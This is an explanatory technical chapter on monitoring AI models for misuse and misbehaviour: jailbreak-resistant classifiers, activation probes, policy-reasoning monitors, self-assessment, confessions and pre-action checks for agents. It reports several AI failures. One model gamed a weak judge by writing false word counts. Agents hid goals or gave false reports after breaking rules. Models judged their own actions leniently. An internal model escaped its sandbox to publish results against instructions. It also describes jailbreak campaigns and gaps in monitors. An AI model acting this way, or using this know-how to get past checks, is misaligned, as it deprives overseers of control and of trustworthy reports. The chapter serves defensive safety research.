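Anthropic also paid people to try to break the system. In a two-month programme, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical. Anthropic then opened a public demo with eight questions for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many questions.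 An automatic grader made the attackers' work easier by showing at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out.

### Reading the answer together with the question

Further testing found attacks that got past both classifiers because the prompt or the answer looked harmless when read alone. These disguises often made the answers worse. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. This difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

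In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the protected model writes it, always with the prompt in its context. Previously, a smaller model had checked the answers and a larger one the prompts. The larger model now did both jobs, so compute rose by half.

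The researchers built two more systems to reduce compute, and paid people up to $35,000 to attack all four. The attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a serious vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. In the table, 100 stands for the compute used by their rebuilt version of the older design, not by the protected model.

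| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

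Attackers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the three newer systems. If the last system were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, its attackers would have found 1.75 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. The evidence that all three improve on the older design is stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. But this comparison is imperfect because the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems.

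Universal jailbreaks also became harder to find. Four attacks on the older design got detailed answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. Nobody in the paid programme managed this against the cascade, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the probe-led system, testers found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find and was not universal.

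### Why the cheap stage uses most of the compute

A cascade's average compute equals the compute of the first check plus the compute of the second times the share of traffic that reaches the second. Its average delay follows the same formula. Here the first check was a small classifier that used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that.

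This is why tuning the escalation rate saves little compute. Escalating 5% of traffic instead of 10% would reduce the total by only about 12% and make the system more likely to miss attacks. Removing the small classifier's compute would reduce the total by 77%.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the two-stage design. Cunningham and colleagues had also switched to newer models and improved the software that runs them. Running the new large classifier on all traffic would have used a third as much compute as the exchange classifier. The cascade itself therefore reduced compute by a factor of about 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the simple formula gives.

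### Reading activations instead of text

The researchers replaced the first stage's small classifier with a linear probe to reduce compute. For each token, the probe multiplies each input activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harm.

The probe needs two operations per activation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe on all the layers needs

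$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. In the running example, a model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000 would need a probe of 1.6 million operations per token. Screening the whole 2,000-token exchange would take 3.2 billion operations, which is less than 2% of what the protected model uses to process one token.

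In their earlier study of re-used representations, Cunningham and colleagues found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model. Retraining the model's last layer as a detector worked better, beating separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size.

By 2026, the probes had improved. The researchers collected about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to jailbreak the model, and set each detector to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped more attacks than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as many as the large one, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more.

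The probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often. A system that refused everything the probe flagged would have affected chemists and biologists most. In a cascade, the extra flags mostly add compute rather than refusals.

The last system's compute figure of 3.5 reflects two savings over the cascade. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes the first stage's 77% share of compute, which reduces the cascade's 27.8 to about 6.4. The probe also escalated only 5.5% of live traffic, compared with 10% for the small classifier, which reduces the 6.4 to 3.5 (6.4 × 0.55). Nearly all the remaining compute goes to the external classifier, so further savings would have to come from escalating less or using a smaller second stage.

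### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

A probe that can stop an answer midway has to give a score after every token. That causes two problems in training.

The first is noise. Some harmless tokens happen to produce a high score, and one of them could block a long, innocent answer. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens. If $z_t$ is the score at token $t$ and $M$ is the number of tokens in the window, the smoothed score is

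$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores +8. The average is about −1.4, so with a cutoff of zero the system would let the text through. A harmful passage usually raises the scores of many tokens in a row, which raises the average. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that it stores one number instead of the last 16 scores.

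The other problem is that each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to classify unfinished text. Suppose two chemistry conversations begin identically and one later turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label the shared beginning harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe would give it a 50% probability of harm, even though it is harmless in both.

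Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by changing how much each token counts towards the training error. The weight of token $t$ is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where the sum covers all the scored positions and $\tau$, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A token that scores +2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4. In the conversation about weapons, training therefore concentrates on the passage where the probe already finds signs of harm, and hardly penalises it for treating the beginning as harmless. In a harmless conversation, any token with a high score gets a large weight, so the probe learns to avoid false alarms. That suits a system in which a single flag stops the rest of the answer.

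Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it further.

### Why probes and classifiers miss different attacks

In the final system, the classifier does not overrule the probe. For each escalated exchange, the system combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives +3 and the classifier gives −1, the combined score is +1.2. With a cutoff of zero, the system would block an exchange that the classifier alone would have let through.

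Combining scores helps only if the two detectors make different mistakes. To test this, the researchers ranked the jailbreak attempts by each detector's score and compared the rankings. The rankings from the probe and the large classifier were less similar than those from the large and small classifiers, even though all three detectors had the same kind of training data. Adding the probe to the large classifier also stopped more attacks than adding the small classifier, even though the small classifier uses far more compute than the probe. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used to measure the result, which slightly inflates the combination's measured performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

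The likely reason is that the detectors use different evidence. An external classifier has to interpret a disguised request itself, and may fail. A jailbreak is useful only if the protected model interprets the request correctly, and the probe reads the activations that form as it does so. Anthropic adds that attackers find these activations much harder to manipulate than the model's answer.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models and used about a millionth of the compute, but they also made mistakes. In a post with the same title, the researchers report that a sentence about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit set off the probe, while joking about a serious subject lowered the probe's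 score. A language model that reads the whole sentence can often correct false alarms like the first. In their tests, a cascade of probe and language model did better than either alone.

If the probe in a cascade lets an attack through, the classifier can't correct the mistake because it never receives the exchange. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the combined score catches 90% of those, the system's recall is 85.5%, even if the classifier would have caught the other 5%. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many unnecessary escalations.

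### What the overhead and refusal figures measure

The 3.5% figure compares one safety system with another, so it doesn't help someone budgeting for chips. Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of compute if the system guards Claude Opus 4. This is close to the result of taking 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% overhead, which is about 0.8%. The two results can only match approximately because the two generations guarded different models, and the same classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller model's compute.

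If cost is proportional to compute, the older system's 23.7% adds 0.76 cents to the 3.2-cent exchange in the running example, and the newer system's 1% adds 0.03 cents. For a service with a million requests a day, that is about $7,600 a day for the older system and $320 for the newer one. At those rates, the older system's cost would reach the $200,000 assumed earlier for a training effort in 26 days, and the newer system's in about 21 months.

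Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% it published in 2025. But the table gives only 0.073% for the older design.

The two numbers measure different things in different systems. Claude's refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points when Anthropic added the 2025 classifiers, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The rebuilt version refused 0.073% of live requests in its first week of use, after the researchers had set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Cunningham and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the small sample and the different thresholds could both contribute.

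Compared with the rebuilt system, refusals fell by about a third rather than 87%. The probe-led system refused 500 requests in a million, more than the two designs before it (380 for the exchange classifier and 360 for the cascade). Its figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results, so the traffic and the protected model also differed. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so none of the rates in the table is strictly a false-positive rate.

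### Google's probes and the million-token prompt

Anthropic's comparison of detectors truncated every exchange at 20,000 tokens. Google's Gemini accepts about a million, and an attacker can hide one harmful request in a very large amount of harmless code. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that ordinary probes fail badly on such prompts. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks and read only the user's side of the conversation.

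The simplest probe averages the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score +10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the average is +0.1, just high enough to flag the prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution, but a prompt with a million tokens has a million chances to produce a misleadingly high score. The researchers' solution, which resembles Anthropic's smoothing, is to calculate a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and use the highest of these averages.

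| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | Attacks missed after a model disguised them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

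The ten-token probe was trained only on short prompts. Training a more conventional probe on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive, because the stored activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory.

The ten-token probe had an overall error rate of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In calculating this rate, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense when attacks are rare. With this weighting, a detector can have an error rate under 3% and still miss two in five of the disguised attacks. A developer should look at the separate rates for false alarms and missed attacks before relying on the combined one.

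Anthropic's probe escalates everything above one threshold, while Google's cascade uses two. It accepts requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. When it sent 8% of requests to the language model, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone. The researchers also report a lower error rate than Flash's at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error are wide and overlap for most of the settings they compared.

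Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Cyberattacks are also hard to screen for, because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals. The ten-token probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions in the test, and Flash wrongly flagged 14.1%.

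### Monitors that reason from a written policy

Probes and trained classifiers learn their rules from examples, so changing a rule means retraining them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a monitor that is more flexible but takes more compute. A developer gives the model a written policy and the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a verdict. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI released the model in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, for anyone to download.

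Suppose a reasoning monitor with 5 billion active parameters checks the 2,000-token exchange in the running example against a 1,000-token policy and writes 300 tokens of reasoning. It processes 3,300 tokens, for a compute overhead of about 8%. If the policy always comes first, the system can keep it in the cache, and the overhead falls to about 6%, close to the 5% for a plain classifier of the same size. But the monitor takes about 1.3 seconds to write its reasoning, a delay the plain classifier mostly avoids because it writes almost nothing.

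The results on accuracy are mixed. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models judged each text against several policies at once and had to get every policy right. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the monitor OpenAI uses internally. The scores look low because of the requirement to get every policy right. With five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time would score only 47% if its errors were independent.

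On two public sets of moderation examples, the small model did at least as well as the large one, so a developer has little reason to choose the larger size without testing both. OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat either model. Similarly, Airbnb's small classifier matched the best commercial models after training on the company's own data. A reasoning monitor is most useful when a kind of harm is new, the rules change often, or the developer has few examples to train on.

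When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict policies and a lot of checking by Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. If the protected models used the rest, that is an overhead of 19%, close to the 20% later reported for OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

To keep the figure from rising further, OpenAI puts small, fast classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner in areas such as biology and self-harm. The classifiers flag anything related to the subject, harmful or not, and Safety Reasoner determines how to handle it. The saving therefore shrinks as more of the traffic concerns the subject. If 2% of conversations concern biology, the monitor in the running example adds less than 0.2% to total compute, plus the compute used by the filter. On a service for biologists, where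 the filter would flag nearly every conversation, the monitor would add almost the full 8%.

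## Having the model report on its own conversation after it answers

Self-report uses little compute because the model has already read the conversation, but a jailbreak that misled the model while it was answering may still mislead it when it reports.

### What self-assessment adds to each request

Since June 2026, Anthropic has run self-assessment on Claude by adding a short instruction after each reply to give a verdict. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, users see neither the instruction nor the verdict, and the system keeps both out of the rest of the conversation. The verdict is about 10 tokens long, which leaves little room for a one-sentence explanation, so Claude may explain only the conversations it flags.

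On Anthropic's live traffic, self-assessment adds less than 2% to compute, close to the 1.5% calculated earlier for a 30-token self-report. Anthropic's newest probe-led classifiers add about 1%, but they screen only for help with a few kinds of weapons, while self-assessment covers many kinds of harm.

Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's verdicts with those of a stronger model prompted to act as a classifier. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

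These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 conversations, 200 of them harmless, and misses 200 harmful ones, so that there are 1,000 harmful conversations in all. If Claude agrees with 780 of the flags, it may have caught anywhere from 580 to 980 of the harmful conversations, depending on which flags it agreed with and how many of the classifier's misses it found.

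The cases Anthropic has found with the method don't depend on that measure. According to the 凤凰网 report, a single business customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams. The method has flagged cases in which Claude itself took actions the user had not authorised.

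### How Claude learned to write the verdicts

According to the 凤凰网 report, Anthropic trained Claude to report on its own conversations in two stages. In the first, a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example verdicts, which Claude learned to imitate. The training counted only errors in the verdict, not in the rest of the conversation, so that Claude wouldn't also learn to imitate the harmful text in the examples.

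The second stage was reinforcement learning in simulated conversations. Claude's score depended on whether its verdict had the right format, correctly identified harm, gave the right category, gave the right subcategory, and correctly recorded a refusal, and on how close its priority score was to the teacher's.

The researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data to test whether Claude had only memorised the categories. Recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80 to 90% or more. A developer may not need to collect examples of every kind of misuse. However, Claude already knew what fraud was from its earlier training, so the experiment is weaker evidence about kinds of harm that nobody has described yet.

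Operators can also change what counts as misuse without retraining the model. If a security team has permission to look for weaknesses in an open-source program, an administrator can add it to the list of allowed targets in the instruction. Claude then stops flagging attacks on that program but still flags attacks on others.

### A poor block but a useful record

When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to the 凤凰网 report. Attackers can see which requests are blocked, so they can reword them and try again.

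Repeated attempts favour the attacker if the check blocks what it flags, but they favour the developer if it only keeps a record. Suppose a check flags 80% of attempts, each independently, and an attacker makes ten. A check that blocks has an 89% chance of letting at least one attempt through, while a check that only records is almost certain to flag at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who already has a reliable disguise may never be flagged, but the developer's advantage is large enough to remain if attempts are somewhat correlated.

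Anthropic therefore lets the conversation continue and groups the flags by organisation every night. Its safety team reviews accounts with several high-priority flags in one day. This review can only limit what the user does next.

### OpenAI's confessions

Self-assessment mainly checks for misuse by the user. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a longer report on whether the model itself did what it was supposed to do. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession. The model lists the instructions and limits the answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

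OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a confession, using two separate rewards. One was for the answer, scored in the usual way, and the other was only for the honesty of the confession, so admitting to a trick could never lower the reward for the answer that contained it.

In one experiment, the model had to write a letter from a chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weak judge that was bad at counting scored both the answer and the confession. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which misled the judge even when the count was wrong. But its confessions became more accurate during the same training, until it admitted nearly every failure.

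*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training can favour honest reports by comparing the chances of earning each reward. If an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, training favours the trick. Honesty is much easier when the model has to report on what it did, because it can point to the trick and the judge can check it. Training favours honest reports as long as the judge accepts a true confession more often than a false one.

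Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unreported is higher. If the model misbehaved in half the cases, for example, it failed to report 8.8% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI found that most of these failures to confess came from real confusion about the instructions.

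With a later version of the training, the model more often reported that it had failed instead of reporting that it was unsure. Results got worse on a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), but most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model reported giving wrong answers but not the reason.

In many of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read the model's confession did worse than one that read its written reasoning, although in some the confession helped. Barak and colleagues warn that a fixed form may miss problems nobody thought to ask about. However, confessions still worked when the model had written no reasoning, which could become important if newer models write down less of it.

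Neither of OpenAI's posts gives a runtime cost. If a confession took 300 tokens in the running example, it would add 17.5% to the operations and about 1.3 cents to the price, compared with less than 0.2 cents for a short verdict. The user would not have to wait for it, and a developer could request confessions only for important tasks.

### What happens without the training

A model that has a way to report itself may not use it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four open models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The tests tempted the models to follow a misleading hint, use a leaked answer or tailor advice to a user's age or other personal characteristics. A separate GPT-5 judge decided which cases deserved a report.

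When reporting was optional, models filed about 16% as many reports as there were cases that deserved one. Making a tool call compulsory raised this to 87%, and rewarding the call raised it to 147%. The extra reports all concerned minor problems. No model rated its own misbehaviour as highly severe. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported one highly severe case but described its severity as low. A developer that uses a model's own priority scores to decide what people review first should therefore test those scores separately from recall.

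The models also tended to choose lenient monitors. When offered an AI and three levels of human reviewer, they mostly picked the AI or the junior reviewer and almost never the lead.

*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested a report that the model writes together with its answer. GPT-5.6 Sol read 100 logs in which an agent had sent a database query and received no result. For each log, it answered a question that depended on the missing result and filled in a form with a section for anything unresolved. In about 70% of the logs, it declared that nothing was unresolved. In an exploratory comparison, the form and the answer both mentioned the missing result in 30 logs, and neither mentioned it in the other 70.

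Yet in a preliminary check, when Rocchia asked the model directly whether any query had failed to return data, it answered yes for all 110 logs. The model could detect the problem but did not report it when given a general form. A specific question after the answer may work better, although developers can only ask about problems they have anticipated.

A small amount of training can carry over to very different situations. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully says whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a second goal, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep that goal secret.

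When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. But the fine-tuned model still pursued the secret goals as successfully as before. The researchers had written those goals into its prompt, so it only had to report an instruction it could still read, which may be easier than recognising a goal it had picked up in training.

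Golchin and Wetter describe work by Lee and others (2026), who trained agents to call a reporting tool during the task when they were scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of their own. This training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

### Does the judge share the author's blind spots?

A small external classifier understands less than the protected model, but the jailbreak that worked on the protected model has not influenced it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects to self-assessment for this reason. Asking the same model for a verdict assumes that the question will free it from the attacker's framing.

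In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models judge their own actions more leniently. They asked ten models to rate actions such as code patches and changed only where the action appeared. The baseline put it in a user's message in a new conversation, while another version put it in the model's own previous reply, as in self-assessment.

In one test, models rated patches for correctness. The baseline ratings scored a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its own previous reply, and to 89% when it wrote the patch and the rating together. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself.

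Neither telling the model that it had written the patch nor more reasoning made much difference. The bias was strongest when the model itself had just produced the action, and in the correctness test it disappeared when another model had produced it. A developer that tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of transcripts could therefore overestimate how well it will work in use.

The simplest remedy is to ask for the verdict in a new conversation, but the model then has to reread everything. An early method, *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and Hull, 2023), similarly had a second copy of the model examine each response, which reduced the success rate of the attacks tested to almost zero on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The table applies GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices to the running example.

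| Report | Tokens processed | Overhead | Added price | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short verdict, same conversation | 30 | 1.5% | under 0.2 cents | under $2,000 |
| Confession of 300 tokens, same conversation | 350 | 17.5% | 1.3 cents | $13,000 |
| Short verdict, new conversation | 2,030 | about 100% | 1.7 cents | $17,000 |

A developer could instead reread a random 1% of conversations for about $170 per million requests. This would show how often the first verdict misses problems in the model's own answers, though it would not catch every miss.

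Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and models that had not been specially trained as monitors. Anthropic trains Claude to match a teacher's verdicts, which mostly concern what the user wanted, so the bias may be weaker in Claude. If Anthropic calculated the 78% from Claude Fable 5's own conversations, as its description implies, that figure already includes any leniency Claude shows towards itself. It would not reveal mistakes that Claude shares with the stronger classifier. Claude can also learn the teacher's blind spots, a limitation that the 凤凰网 report mentions.

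There is also evidence that a model can judge its own answer well even when the answer is bad. Chinese developers train some models to censor political subjects. Qwen3 models, for example, often give false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests, although they sometimes answer correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked such models to classify their own answers as true or false. The models did almost as well as an uncensored model, so training had changed their answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

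A jailbreak that only overcomes a model's reluctance may leave its judgement intact, in which case self-assessment would catch the attack. Self-assessment may still miss attacks that hide the harm, such as the encrypted programming tasks.

### When the model knows and reports falsely

A report can also be wrong even when the model had the relevant facts. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined agents that broke a rule after reading the fact that made their action forbidden. Their later reports were false 5% of the time for Gemma-4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen3.8 and 71% for Muse. Some agents asked for permission only after acting, and 70% of the reports that followed such a request were false, compared with 8% of the others. A monitor that tracks the order of an agent's actions could use a late request as a warning sign.

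Training can make self-reports more or less reliable. In *AuditBench* (2026), models trained to keep a hidden behaviour secret confessed to it less often than models without that training. OpenAI's separate rewards avoid creating an incentive to hide things, but a developer could undo this by later penalising answers the model had confessed to.

Confession training also changes the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, which could affect its other abilities. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the system switches on only for the report, so the main model's answers stay the same.

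None of this guarantees honesty in a model that deliberately deceives its developer. The 凤凰网 report acknowledges that a model able to hide something in its answer could also hide it in its self-assessment. For agents, the developer can compare an agent's report with records that the model does not write. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) identified rule violations from tool logs and the server's final state, and found that agents' final reports often left them out.

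## Where to put the check: blocking, streaming or after the fact

A self-report arrives after the answer, so it can only affect what happens next. Most other checks can run at any of several points, and the choice determines how long the user waits and how much harm can happen before anyone responds. The table compares four positions for the running example, in which the protected model writes a 500-token answer at 50 tokens a second, and assumes the check catches the harm.

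| Position | What the user waits for | Harm possible before the check responds |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | The whole draft and the check, so more than 10 seconds | None |
| During streaming, with 40 tokens held back | About 0.8 seconds at the start | Whatever the user has already read |
| Before an agent's action takes effect | The check, at every action it covers | Damage from earlier actions |
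| Afterwards | Nothing | Everything up to the response |

A check that reads only the request avoids most of the ten-second wait, because it can run while the protected model reads the prompt. But it can't catch a harmful answer to a request that looks innocent.

With a held-back buffer, the user waits once at the start, and the text then scrolls at its normal speed. If a detector needs $k$ tokens of harmful text before it reacts, and the buffer holds $b$ tokens, the user sees the first $k-b$ of them. A detector that needs 100 tokens would let 60 through a 40-token buffer, or about 210 characters. That is only the opening of long instructions on building a weapon, but a leaked password is much shorter, so the user might already have all of it. A 100-token buffer would let none of the harmful text through, but the user would wait two seconds.

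Much of the harm from agents comes from their actions, so the system can show their text immediately and hold back only their commands for checking. This adds a delay to every action the check covers.

### How long a response can wait

A slow check is acceptable if somebody can still repair the damage when it responds. Suppose a misbehaving agent causes damage worth $v$ an hour until someone stops it, and a share $u$ of that damage can be undone. If the check leads to a stop after $d$ hours, the permanent damage is $(1-u)vd$. A developer that accepts at most $M$ in permanent damage per incident can therefore tolerate a delay of

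$$d = \frac{M}{(1-u)\,v}$$

Suppose an agent is deleting $1,000 worth of files an hour, and the company will accept a loss of $50. With no backups, the check can take three minutes. If backups can restore 90% of the files, it can take 30 minutes, and if they can restore 99%, it can take five hours.

The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily. When it happens all at once, a late check can't limit it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack. After an hour of trying, the model got out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

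Less of the harm can be undone as time passes, because backups expire and other people copy what has leaked. A check for weapons instructions should run before the answer is sent or while it streams, because nobody can make a reader forget them. A nightly review may still prevent most of the losses from an investment scam, because the group running it needs many sessions to find its victims.

### Checking an agent's action before it runs

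Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes most of these decisions instead.

Many actions skip the classifier. Claude can read and search files without a check because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review those edits later in version control, which records every change. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. This follows the reversibility rule. If 30 of an agent's 100 actions need a one-second check, the checks add 30 seconds instead of 100.

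The classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two stages. In the first stage, it writes one token, yes or no, and is told to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it rereads the same text and reasons before deciding. The two prompts differ only in the last instruction, so nearly all the input for the second stage comes from the KV cache. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but leaves out the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Adding the explanations and the output of the agent's tools made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

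Anthropic measured errors on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which Claude was overeager, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrongly blocked actions by a factor of about 21, but it also clears some of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For irreversible actions, a developer might do better to skip the second stage and ask the user about everything the first one flags.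 On these figures, that would interrupt the user for about one in 12 harmless actions.

The two stages also limit the delay. Suppose the first takes half a second and the second takes four seconds to write 200 tokens of reasoning at 50 tokens a second. If the first stage flags 8.5% of actions, the average delay is 0.5 + 0.085 × 4 = 0.84 seconds. Reasoning about every action would take nearly five times as long.

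A false alarm rarely stops the work, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block over 100 harmless actions checked by the classifier, so ending the session at every block would make long tasks impractical.

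Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with human approval. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. They were working in a practice environment and had little to lose, so people working on their own projects might be more careful.

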